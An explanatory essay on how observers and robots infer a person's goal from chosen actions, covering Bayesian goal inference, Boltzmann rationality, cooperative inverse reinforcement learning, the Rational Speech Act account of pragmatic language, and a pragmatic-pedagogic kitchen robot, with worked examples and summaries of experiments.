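# Inferring a person's goal from the action they chose: pragmatic inference in human-robot cooperation

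## How a choice reveals a goal

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People rely on it whenever they help one another without waiting for instructions, and a helpful robot needs some version of it because nobody spells out everything they want. Psychologists have studied it as part of ordinary social understanding. Roboticists have programmed it into machines, and some have tried to get machines to learn it. In pragmatic inference, a more demanding form, the observer also considers that the person may have chosen the action partly for what an observer would learn from it.

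A woman is carrying a heavy box down an office corridor to either the post room or the storeroom, and a colleague further along wants to open the right door for her. Halfway down is a kitchen with a door at each end. Cutting through it is a shorter way to the post room, but makes no difference if she is going to the storeroom. She walks past the kitchen, so the colleague opens the storeroom door. Her walking along the corridor would have told him little by itself, since it leads to both rooms, but he could infer her goal because she didn't take the short cut.

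### The rival goal

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the goal before seeing the action. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the person had that goal. Multiplying the two for each goal and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, the observer's new belief about the goal.

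Suppose the colleague first thinks the two rooms equally likely. Someone going to the storeroom walks past the kitchen half the time, while someone going to the post room nearly always takes the short cut and walks past one time in ten. Multiplying each room's prior by the probability of walking past gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the storeroom and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the post room, so the posterior on the storeroom is 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%.

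The thought "she would have acted differently if she had wanted the post room" corresponds to the one-in-ten likelihood of her walking past the kitchen under that rival goal. The inference depends mostly on this number. If the kitchen were bricked up, everybody would walk past it whatever they wanted, so both likelihoods would be 1 and the posterior would stay at 50%, even though she had taken exactly the same steps. The prior also matters. On a day when nine boxes in ten go to the post room, her walking past raises the probability of the storeroom only from 10% to 36%.

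People seem to reason like this. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three lettered goals, and stopped each animation partway to ask which goal the dot was after. The wall in the middle was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal straight through the gap than when it took a similar path round a solid wall. If the dot then turned towards that goal, they quickly changed their minds. The best-fitting model explained this as a change of goal on the way.

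*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) reports a sharper test. Students ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet, X. The full Bayesian calculation matched their ranking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98). A simpler version used only the likelihood, meaning how probable each choice would be if X were the chooser's favourite, and it tended to reverse the students' ranking (−0.51). For example, someone who loves X is more likely to pick it over one alternative than over two, because there is less competition, yet picking it over two is stronger evidence that they love it. To judge the evidence correctly, an observer also has to consider how probable the choice would be for someone who did not care about X.

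This inference assumes that the observer knows the options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can conclude that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence of what somebody wanted, since they could have left the shoes in a heap. But Jeon and colleagues point out that the robot has to guess what the unlisted options were and may guess wrong. For example, a colleague who doesn't know that the cleaners have shut the kitchen will be confident about the storeroom without good reason.

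### How sharply people choose

The one in ten above came from nowhere. To get such figures for new situations an observer needs a rule that runs from goals to actions, and the usual one is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action, goal)) / sum of the same expression over all available actions

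Here Q is the value of the action for that goal, including everything that follows from it. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows, she gets closer to always picking the best action, or picking with equal probability among actions tied for best.

In this example, the post room is 10 metres away through the kitchen and 12 along the corridor, and the storeroom is 12 metres away by either route. Each metre lowers a route's utility by one unit. With equal priors, β changes the colleague's conclusions as follows.

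| β | Chance that someone bound for the post room walks past the kitchen | Belief in the storeroom if she walks past | Belief in the storeroom if she turns in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 65% | 41% |
| 1 | 12% | 81% | 36% |
| 2 | 2% | 97% | 34% |
| very large | 0% | 100% | 33% |

The same few steps leave the colleague undecided or certain, depending on how carefully he thinks she chooses. In the last column, though, turning into the kitchen never lowers the probability of the storeroom below a third, however large β gets, because someone going to the storeroom has no reason to avoid the kitchen and goes through it half the time.

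The rule has a long history in psychology and economics as a special case of Luce's choice rule, and it is the default in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from a short set of axioms. The central axiom is that the relative preference between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. This axiom fails when options are near-copies of each other. If the colleague counts "past the kitchen on the left" and "past the kitchen on the right" as separate actions, the chance that someone bound for the storeroom walks past the kitchen rises from a half to two thirds, although nothing about her has changed.

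The observer also doesn't know the right value of β. Baker and colleagues found that a high value fits very well for people who take the shortest path and very badly for erratic ones, while a low value fits moderately well for nearly everyone. Methods that learn from human feedback usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the data, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying it with the reliability of each judgement. The model should include some noise, at least when it describes how people interpret each other's choices, because Jern and colleagues found in a further experiment that participants did not expect others to choose perfectly.

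### From watching to helping

A destination is a simple kind of goal. Someone making breakfast trades speed against mess and cost, and researchers write such trade-offs as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that might happen. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998, though control engineers had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore compute a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one, using the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood. This is the corridor calculation with reward functions in place of rooms.

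IRL usually assumes that the person acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), thought this was the wrong starting point for a robot that is supposed to help. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. A lesser problem is that a robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

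They instead proposed the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Its two players are a human, who has a goal θ that stays fixed throughout, and a robot. Both know which goals are possible and how probable each one is, but only the human knows θ. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the hidden goal θ. Only the human sees that reward, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan; otherwise the robot could infer the goal from it. The players try to maximise their total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the corridor, θ is the room, and the shared reward might be a point if the right door is open when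 she gets there, minus a penalty for every metre she carries the box.

The rules give the human no separate reward for teaching and the robot none for learning. The incentive comes from the reward they share, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with an example. A woman can make two items by hand, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.52 and she works as if alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot running IRL then concludes only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.04 on her own work, but the robot would have inferred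 that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the partner. The IRL robot's strategy is a best response to a person who acts as if alone. But acting as if alone is not the person's best response to an IRL robot, so a sensible person will tend not to act the way the robot assumes.

### What changes when the person knows

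It is easy to run two thoughts together at this point:

- She would have acted differently had she wanted something else.
- She would have acted differently had she wanted something else and known that I was learning from her.

In plain goal inference, the observer considers only what the person wanted. Pragmatic inference requires the observer to consider what the person knew as well, because it assumes the person chose the action with its effect on the observer's beliefs in mind.

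When the woman walks past the kitchen, the plain version of the inference is enough. When she turns into the kitchen, her colleague is left with the one-third chance in the table, because she might well have done the same if she wanted the storeroom. He can infer more if she knew he was about to open a door. If she had wanted the storeroom, walking past the kitchen would have been no harder for her and would have spared him a wrong guess. Since she didn't walk past, he can conclude that she isn't going to the storeroom.

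Researchers formalise the difference with four models, each built on the one before. Suppose the colleague is a robot and β is very large. The literal human acts towards her goal as if nobody were learning from her action, and on the way to the storeroom she cuts through the kitchen half the time. The literal robot assumes the human is literal, so after she turns into the kitchen it still gives the storeroom a one in three chance. The pedagogic human also considers what the literal robot will infer from her action, so when she wants the storeroom she walks past the kitchen. The pragmatic robot assumes the human is pedagogic, so after she turns into the kitchen it rules out the storeroom.

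Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, label these models H0, R1, H2 and R3. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define nearly the same four models but call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic" as well. The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where the Rational Speech Act (RSA) account describes a listener who reasons about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener.

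Models of the pedagogic human differ on why she informs the robot. In the model that Milli and Dragan adopted from an earlier study of human teaching by Ho and colleagues, she gets a bonus for every increase in the robot's belief in the truth, so she values informing it for its own sake. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give her no such bonus. She informs the robot only to the extent that it gets more done as a result, so she has no reason to inform it if its help doesn't depend on what it believes.

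The models can also be mismatched. Suppose the human is literal, wants the storeroom, and happens to cut through the kitchen. The pragmatic robot is wrongly certain that she wants the post room. The literal robot also leans towards the post room, but it keeps enough doubt that it might wait or ask. In the opposite mismatch, with a pedagogic human and a literal robot, the robot remains unsure even though she has in effect shown it her goal. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches someone walk on a pavement and has to learn whether walking on the grass beside it is allowed. There too, one mismatch makes the inference too strong and the other makes it too weak. The robot cannot tell from a single action which kind of person it is dealing with, since a turn into the kitchen looks the same either way.

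Pragmatic inference is also more work, because the robot needs a model of a person who has a model of a robot. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) deliberately avoid this nesting in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* by treating a human and a robot assistant as a single agent with one shared plan.

Whether pragmatic inference helps or misleads depends largely on whether people choose their actions to inform, and do so in roughly the way the model assumes. A separate question is whether designers have to build the inference in. Fisac and colleagues, like Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, write it into the robot as equations. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets only a reward and a partner to practise with. The shared reward gives it a reason to interpret its partner's actions carefully, but does not guarantee that it will learn to. Whether it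 does must also depend heavily on the human model, the simulated person with whom the agent trains, because the agent cannot learn to recognise pedagogy from a partner who never acts to inform.

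## A word game and the Rational Speech Act account

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners often understand more than a speaker's words literally mean, because they expect the speaker to be cooperative. If a woman answers "Do you have siblings?" with "I have a brother", most people conclude that she has one brother and no sisters. As Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) note in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, her answer would also be true if she had two brothers, or a brother and a sister. But a cooperative speaker with a sister would have mentioned her. Linguists call this kind of conclusion an implicature.

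An implicature depends on what else the speaker might have meant. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, imagine a bakery that sells Black Forest cake and two kinds of apple pie, one plain and one with a cinnamon crumb topping. A customer who asks for "apple pie" gets the plain one, since she would have mentioned the topping if she had wanted it. If the bakery has no plain pie that day, she gets the one with the topping when she makes the same request.

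Grice's maxims for cooperative speech are to be truthful, relevant, informative and clear. Goodman and Frank (2016) write in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that linguists have struggled to turn these maxims into a formal theory, and that informal versions predict which interpretation listeners will favor but not how strongly. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) account, which Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, builds on another of Grice's ideas, that talking is "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior". On this view, choosing a word is an action like any other, so a listener can work out what the speaker meant much as the colleague in the corridor works out where the woman with the box is going.

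### The equations

Three objects lie on a table: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of them and may say only one word, which has to be "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". She says "blue".

The calculation starts with a literal listener, who knows what the words mean and nothing else:

L₀(object | word) = 1 / (number of objects the word is true of), or 0 if the word is false of the object

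On hearing "blue", he gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. (Later versions of the account also give him a prior over the objects.) The speaker chooses her word with this listener in mind:

S(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(object | word) − cost(word)])

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with the rationality parameter α in place of β. The value of a word is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would assign to the right object, minus the effort of saying the word. When α is 1 and words take no effort, the speaker chooses as follows.

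| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

She prefers "circle" for the blue circle because it fits nothing else on the table. No single word picks out the blue square, so she has no reason to prefer either of the two that fit. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

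L(object | word) ∝ S(word | object) × P(object)

She would say "blue" with probability 1/2 if she meant the blue square and 1/3 if she meant the circle. If he thinks the three objects are equally likely beforehand, he can rescale these numbers to sum to 1, which gives 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. He leans towards the square because she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle.

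The listener only leans towards the blue square, because at α = 1 the speaker still calls the circle "blue" a third of the time. At α = 4 she would do so only one time in 17, and he would be 89% sure of the square. At α = 0 she picks any true word at random, so he considers the two objects equally likely. Word costs can also cancel the inference. If "circle" cost 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) more than the other words, she would say "blue" half the time for either object, and hearing it would not help him tell them apart. Priors can reverse the inference. At α = 1, a listener who starts out thinking the circle twice as likely as the blue square still favours the circle after hearing "blue", with probability 0.57.

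A more sophisticated speaker could choose her words for the pragmatic listener, and a more sophisticated listener could reason about that speaker, but in this example the extra round only raises the listener's probability from 0.60 to 0.64. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) includes both depths of recursion among its textbook models of such games.

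### The 2012 experiment

Frank and Goodman tested the equations on 745 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one set of three objects that differed in two of three features (colour, shape and texture) and answered one question by splitting a bet of 100 among the possible answers.

Each group answered a different question. The 206 people in the speaker condition saw one object with a dotted outline and bet on which word a speaker would use for it. The 263 in the listener condition learned that a speaker had used a particular word, such as "blue", and bet on which object she meant. The 276 in the salience condition had the same task as the listeners, except that they didn't know the word the speaker had used. Because they couldn't use the word's meaning, their bets measured which object people expect others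 to talk about. Frank and Goodman used the average of these bets as the prior.

This left little to adjust. They fixed α at 1, gave every word the same cost, and took the prior from the data. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners, although the salience bets alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19.

The 0.99 correlation is partly due to easy cases. When only one object on the screen is blue, any sensible model predicts that people will put everything on it after hearing "blue" and nothing on the others. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, it fell to 0.87.

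### What the account came to cover

Goodman and Frank's 2016 review describes a wide range of uses for the model. "Some of the letters had checks inside" suggests that not all of them did, and the model predicted how strongly people would draw that conclusion. It also predicted how the conclusion changes with what the speaker knows, for instance when she hasn't opened every letter. In other studies, experimenters varied how quickly a speaker could type a message or how much money it cost her, and listeners took this into account, as the model's cost term implies.

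For figurative language the basic equations are not enough. Someone who says her kettle cost a thousand dollars is probably complaining about the price. To reach that conclusion, the listener has to be unsure what kind of speaker he is dealing with and infer this together with the meaning:

P(meaning, speaker type | words) ∝ P(words | meaning, speaker type) × P(speaker type) × P(meaning)

One type of speaker wants to convey the price and another wants to convey how she feels about it. A thousand-dollar kettle is so implausible that the listener infers the second type. Similar models cover irony, some metaphors, and vague words like "tall", where the listener has to infer how tall someone must be for the speaker to call them tall. The same extension would let a robot consider both a literal and a pedagogic human when it doesn't know which one it is helping.

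"Rational" here describes what listeners assume about speakers, but real speakers often say more than the model's rational speaker would. If one friend in a picture wears only glasses and another wears glasses and a hat, "glasses" should be enough to pick out the first, but people tend to say "glasses and no hat". Goodman and Frank suggest the extra words may be a sensible precaution in case the listener misses the implicature.

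Scale is a harder problem because the calculation compares every possible word with every possible meaning, which becomes impractical when there are many of either. *Looking forward* (2025), a survey of linguistic theory and methods, objects that RSA models mostly explain toy domains with few meanings and alternatives, and tend to have many free parameters, some of them hard to interpret psychologically.

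### Do listeners reason this way?

In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) reexamined the 2012 experiment and found that most of its trials could not have tested the central claim. In about a third of the trials, the word fitted only one object. In another 40%, reasoning about the speaker could not have separated the candidates. Only about 17% were like the blue square example, where a listener who considers the words the speaker didn't use should prefer one object.

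They therefore compared RSA with a simpler model, in which the listener uses only the literal meaning of the word and the measured salience of the objects. Their first experiment had 3,374 participants and used boots, mitts, fish and tables instead of geometric shapes. The simpler model fitted slightly but significantly better, at 0.89 against 0.87, or 0.61 against 0.52 when predictions of 0 and 100 were excluded.

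The most important trials had the same structure as the blue square example, with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. When listeners heard "blue", 49% chose the blue boot, whereas the equations with equal priors give 60%. In two further experiments the figures were 64% and 61%, so Sikos and colleagues concluded that the even split had been a fluke. But the equations also give 60% for the blue boot when the word is "boot", and only 45% and 37% of listeners chose it in those two experiments. The last experiment included a story about disarming a bomb, which participants rated as more engaging, but they responded no more pragmatically.

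RSA can't easily explain why a colour word prompts the inference but a shape word doesn't. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object, so an adjective on its own makes them stop and think.

In another set of trials, RSA predicted listeners' choices correctly, but for the wrong reason. The screen showed two blue boots and a blue mitt, and when the speaker said "blue", 79% of listeners chose the mitt, which stands out as the odd one. A speaker who meant the mitt would have said "mitt", so "blue" should have meant one of the boots. RSA predicted the mitt only because its measured salience outweighed this inference from the unused word.

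When participants had to describe the blue mitt next to a blue boot and a green boot, 94% chose the informative word, "mitt". As listeners, though, they seldom seemed to expect others to be as informative. The simpler model still involves some reasoning about speakers, since the salience question is about what somebody is trying to refer to. The experiments count specifically against the inference from words the speaker could have used, at least in a one-round game.

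In Franke and Degen (2016), *Reasoning in Reference Games*, 51 people each played 66 rounds as listeners, enough to study individuals. The fixed list of messages had no word for some features, which produced two kinds of puzzle. Suppose there is no word for "square", and "red" could refer to a red square or a red triangle. A speaker who picked any true word at random would always say "red" for the square, but only half the time for the triangle. A listener could therefore favour the square, at two to one, without assuming that the speaker was trying to help, which is plain goal inference. In the harder puzzles, which resemble the blue square example, a random speaker would use the ambiguous word equally often for both candidates. The listener can favour one candidate only by assuming that the speaker chose her word to be informative, which is pragmatic inference.

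Players found the intended object in 77% of the easier puzzles and 57% of the harder ones. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%. A model in which people reason to different depths predicted their choices better than one in which everyone reasons alike. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) repeated the test with 254 people. They used plainer pictures because superficial resemblances in the originals sometimes led people to the right answer. Players again fell roughly into three groups. Duff and colleagues compare the sizes of these groups.

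| How the listener interprets a message | What it can solve | Franke and Degen | Mayn and Demberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its literal meaning alone | Neither kind of puzzle | 30% | 34% |
| As if the speaker picked any true word at random | Easier puzzles | 56% | 26% |
| As if the speaker chose the word to be informative | Both kinds | 14% | 40% |

Even on the higher estimate, most players did not consistently draw the pragmatic inference that the RSA account is known for. The middle group, who solve only the easier puzzles, may not be simulating a random speaker either. In an earlier study by Mayn and Demberg, players knew that the messages came from a simple computer program that ignored how informative they were. They should have favoured the red square two to one, but they treated it as an even guess. Skill at logical puzzles and at reading other people's mental states predicted success,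 but Mayn and Demberg found no evidence that working memory mattered.

Duff and colleagues defend Grice. They argue that people can reason pragmatically but start with an easier strategy, and try a more demanding one when the first doesn't identify a single object. They built a simulated player that learns by reinforcement which strategy is worth the effort, and it reproduced the gradual improvement and the differences between individuals. They then tested a prediction of the simulation on human players. As predicted, those who persisted longer in searching for a solution to a problem drew more pragmatic inferences, though some of the results didn't match the simulation's exact figures.

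Duff and colleagues gave the simulated player all three strategies, including the pragmatic one, and the player used reinforcement learning only to learn when to use each one. The simulation is evidence about how an agent might come to rely on pragmatic inference it already has, but it does not show whether learning could produce that inference.

Listeners also adjust their inferences to who they think is speaking. Mayn and colleagues gave 160 people the easier kind of puzzle and said the messages came either from an adult or from a four-year-old, whose photograph they showed. Out of 100 points, participants put 70.7 on the implied object when the speaker was an adult and 62.2 when it was the child. Some explained that a small child might not have thought of the better word. But in a version without the photograph, the difference was too small to be sure of, and even with an adult speaker,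 33 of 80 people said they had guessed.

Mayn and colleagues model the adjustment with a listener who reasons about a mixture of two speakers, one who always picks the most informative word and one who picks any true word at random. A single weight, λ, sets how strongly the listener believes the speaker is the informative one. A robot could use the same weighted mixture to avoid the overconfidence that comes from treating every human as pedagogic.

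### From words to actions

This reasoning can also apply to a person moving around a room if we replace utterances with actions and objects with goals. Roboticists have made this substitution for several kinds of help, including teaching by demonstration and following instructions. But it changes two things.

RSA's recursion starts from a literal listener, who looks up what words mean. An action such as walking past a kitchen has no dictionary meaning, so in robotics the recursion usually starts from a literal human, who does what gets her to her goal. The literal robot reasons about this human, which is enough to solve the easier puzzles above. It is therefore a step beyond RSA's literal listener, who doesn't reason about a speaker.

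Actions also do more than inform. Saying "blue" leaves the table as it was, and the speaker has no reason to say it except to be understood. Carrying a box past the kitchen brings the woman closer to the storeroom, takes effort, and may rule out other routes. The observer can't assume she chose her path to inform anyone, and she has to weigh what her colleague will learn against the extra distance she walks. In the basic RSA account, the speaker values informing the listener for its own sake. With actions, it is often more natural to model the person as valuing only the outcome, as Fisac and colleagues did for their pedagogic human.

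In *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018) study a game partway between the two. Two players see the same six objects, which differ in shape, colour and position. Each object also has a letter, which only one player can see, and a digit, which only the other can see. The players have to find the object with a given combination, such as B2. They take turns, either sending a message of one or two words or clicking on an object, which ends the game.

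In one game, the player who could see the letters began with "square". Her partner took this to mean that the square probably had a B. He could see that its digit was not a 2, so he replied "circle". She learned from his reply that a circle had a 2. She could also tell that the square did not have a 2, because he would have clicked on it if it had. She clicked on the right circle.

Khani and colleagues' model of these players scores a correct click at +100, a wrong one at −100 and every action, including a click, at −50. Informing the partner earns no separate reward, so a message is worth sending only if it makes a correct click likely enough to offset the 50-point penalty. The probability that a player chooses an action rises steeply with the action's expected gain.

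A number k, the pragmatic depth, sets how far the players reason about each other. At k = 0, a player treats every arrangement of the partner's hidden letters or digits that fits the literal meaning of the messages as equally likely. At higher depths, she updates her beliefs by asking what a shallower partner would have done:

belief at depth k after the action ∝ P(action | hidden arrangement, partner at depth k − 1) × belief at depth k before the action

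At k = 1 this is the pragmatic listener of the RSA account, except that the alternatives to a message now include clicks as well as other messages. "Circle" can also take on a narrower meaning. It suggests that more than one circle is suitable, because a partner with only one suitable circle might have said "top circle".

To see whether people play like this, Khani and colleagues had 168 pairs play ten games each and measured the probability the model assigned to the players' actions. Reducing k from 1 to 0 lowered the average log-likelihood of an action by 0.21. In natural logarithms, that makes each human action about a fifth less probable on average. In another version of the model, looking one step ahead instead of two lowered the average by only 0.05. A version that considered only the latest message did better overall, but worse from the third turn onwards.

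This is better evidence for pragmatic reasoning than a good fit to single words, because the comparison removes the pragmatic step and measures what is lost. But it is based on averages over many players, so it doesn't show how many of them reasoned pragmatically. Players also never had to interpret a click, because the first click ended the game. They interpreted messages and, sometimes, their partner's choice to send a message instead of clicking. Someone helping in a kitchen also has to interpret actions that complete part of the task.

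## A kitchen robot that reads waiting as information

In the game of paperclips and staples, a woman whose θ was 0.52 did better to make one of each because of what the robot made next, even though her own two items were worth slightly less to her that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated for which values of θ this is the better choice. A robot running IRL copies her choice on a larger scale, so she is choosing between 92 paperclips, 92 staples and 51 of each, counting her own two items.

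A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, so 51 of each are worth 51, 92 paperclips are worth 92θ, and 92 staples are worth 92(1 − θ). She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Someone acting as if she were alone would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Suppose the robot knows that she chooses this way. When she makes one of each, the robot can no longer conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, only that θ is somewhere in that range. The average is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. If she makes two paperclips, the robot's average estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.78, but it still makes 90 more. Neither partner could now do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and one between a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot is called a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

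Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a larger problem, in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to manage alone from a random starting square. The reward at each square depended on its distance from three or ten landmarks, and θ determined how good or bad it was to be near each one. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator chose her route by a different score:

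score = reward along the route − η × (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the difference between the landmarks she passes and those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her θ. The weight η sets how much reward she will give up to reduce it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, she visited both good areas on the map, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much closer to the truth.

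They compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn reward functions for each number of landmarks. After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward from not knowing θ, and its estimates were also better on two other measures. In a follow-up, they varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and the instructive demonstrator did best when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route, and one that expects perfection is also hard to teach because many reward functions have the same best route, so the human can't show it which one is hers.

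The robot in these experiments was literal throughout, and only the human adapted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies for both partners amounts to a planning problem for a single coordinator, who tells each of them what to do without knowing θ. They acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's plan. People also make mistakes, and these strategies don't allow for them.

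### Four equations

Fisac and colleagues modeled the human's choices as noisy instead of perfectly rational. They adapted Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's model of teaching, which had predicted how people teach and learn from each other in experiments. In *Great Innovative Ideas*, Fisac compares the robot they had in mind to "a keen apprentice" who follows what the other person is doing and also considers how that person expects the apprentice to interpret it.

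In each turn the robot begins to move, and the human sees what it is doing before she chooses her own action. The central quantity is Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ). It is the best result the pair can expect if the kitchen is in state s, the robot's belief about her goal is b, she does a_H, the robot does a_R, and her goal is really θ. She follows the Boltzmann rule with this Q:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

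In the corridor example, the value of an action was how far it got the woman towards her room. Here it also includes everything the robot will later do because of what it learned from the action. Fisac and colleagues assume she can work out the robot's current belief, which a real person could only estimate. They rely on the noise in her choices to account for her errors.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with her policy as the likelihood:

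b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

It chooses its own action before it knows what she will do, so it averages over her possible goals and over her likely responses to each action:

a_R = the action that maximises the sum, over a_H and θ, of Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) × π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

Finally, a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of acting well next turn, ties these together:

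Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × expected value of Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. The primes mark the next turn's state, the updated belief, and the actions the two partners will then choose by the rules above.

These equations are circular. To update its belief, the robot needs to know how likely her action was under each goal. That depends on Q, and Q depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on its updated belief. An IRL robot avoids this problem because it can work out in advance what a person would do for each goal if nobody were learning from her. A pragmatic robot can't work out what her action means without also working out how it will respond. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, a set of values that all four equations leave unchanged. They find it by starting from a guess and recalculating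 until the values stop changing.

The reward r does not depend on what the robot believes, so the belief affects Q only by changing the robot's later actions. If every recipe needed toast next and only the robot could make it, the robot would make toast whatever it believed, and the human would have no reason to use a turn correcting that belief.

### Soup or salad

In a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, a human and a robot prepare spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both can chop or slice each food, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. If both work on the same food at once, they receive a large penalty, which stands for something like an injury, and the game ends. The human can't or won't say what she wants. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, so she cannot make it without the robot.

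She wants soup. The robot starts out confident that she wants salad.

On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach, which would ruin the soup. A literal robot assumes she is acting as if it already knew her goal. If she wanted salad, she could presumably leave the spinach to the robot, so her waiting is weak evidence against salad. A pragmatic robot assumes she is keeping track of what it believes and what it will do next. Under this assumption, she would strongly prefer to add the spinach herself if she wanted salad. Since she waited, she probably wants soup.

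As a made-up example, suppose the robot is 90% sure that a person wants salad rather than soup. If she wanted soup, she would wait 90% of the time. If the literal robot thinks she would wait 40% of the time when she wants salad, seeing her wait raises its belief in soup only from 10% to 20%. If the pragmatic robot thinks she would wait 5% of the time when she wants salad, its belief in soup rises to 67%.

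In the simulation, the pragmatic robot revised its estimate of her goal, and the two of them made the soup. The literal robot never inferred her goal. Her actions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the robot interpreted them. The pragmatic interpretation is reliable only if its assumption about the spinach is correct, and a person who waits for some other reason would mislead the robot. Milli and Dragan proved that pairing a pragmatic robot with a literal human always does worse than pairing a literal robot with a pragmatic human.

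Fisac and colleagues then solved a game with four recipes and varied how rational the human was. They compared two pairs, a pragmatic robot helping a pedagogic human and the literal robot and human of standard IRL. The table gives the share of games in which each pair made the right recipe.

| Human's rationality | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Literal robot, literal human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 29% | 24% |
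| β = 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| β = 5 | 97% | 46% |
| Perfectly rational | 100% | 71% |

When the human is very erratic, neither pair does much better than choosing one of the four recipes at random. The advantage grows quickly as she becomes more careful. At β = 2.5 the pragmatic pair already does about as well as the literal pair does with a human who never makes a mistake. (An earlier version of the paper gave a single comparison, 86% against 15%.)

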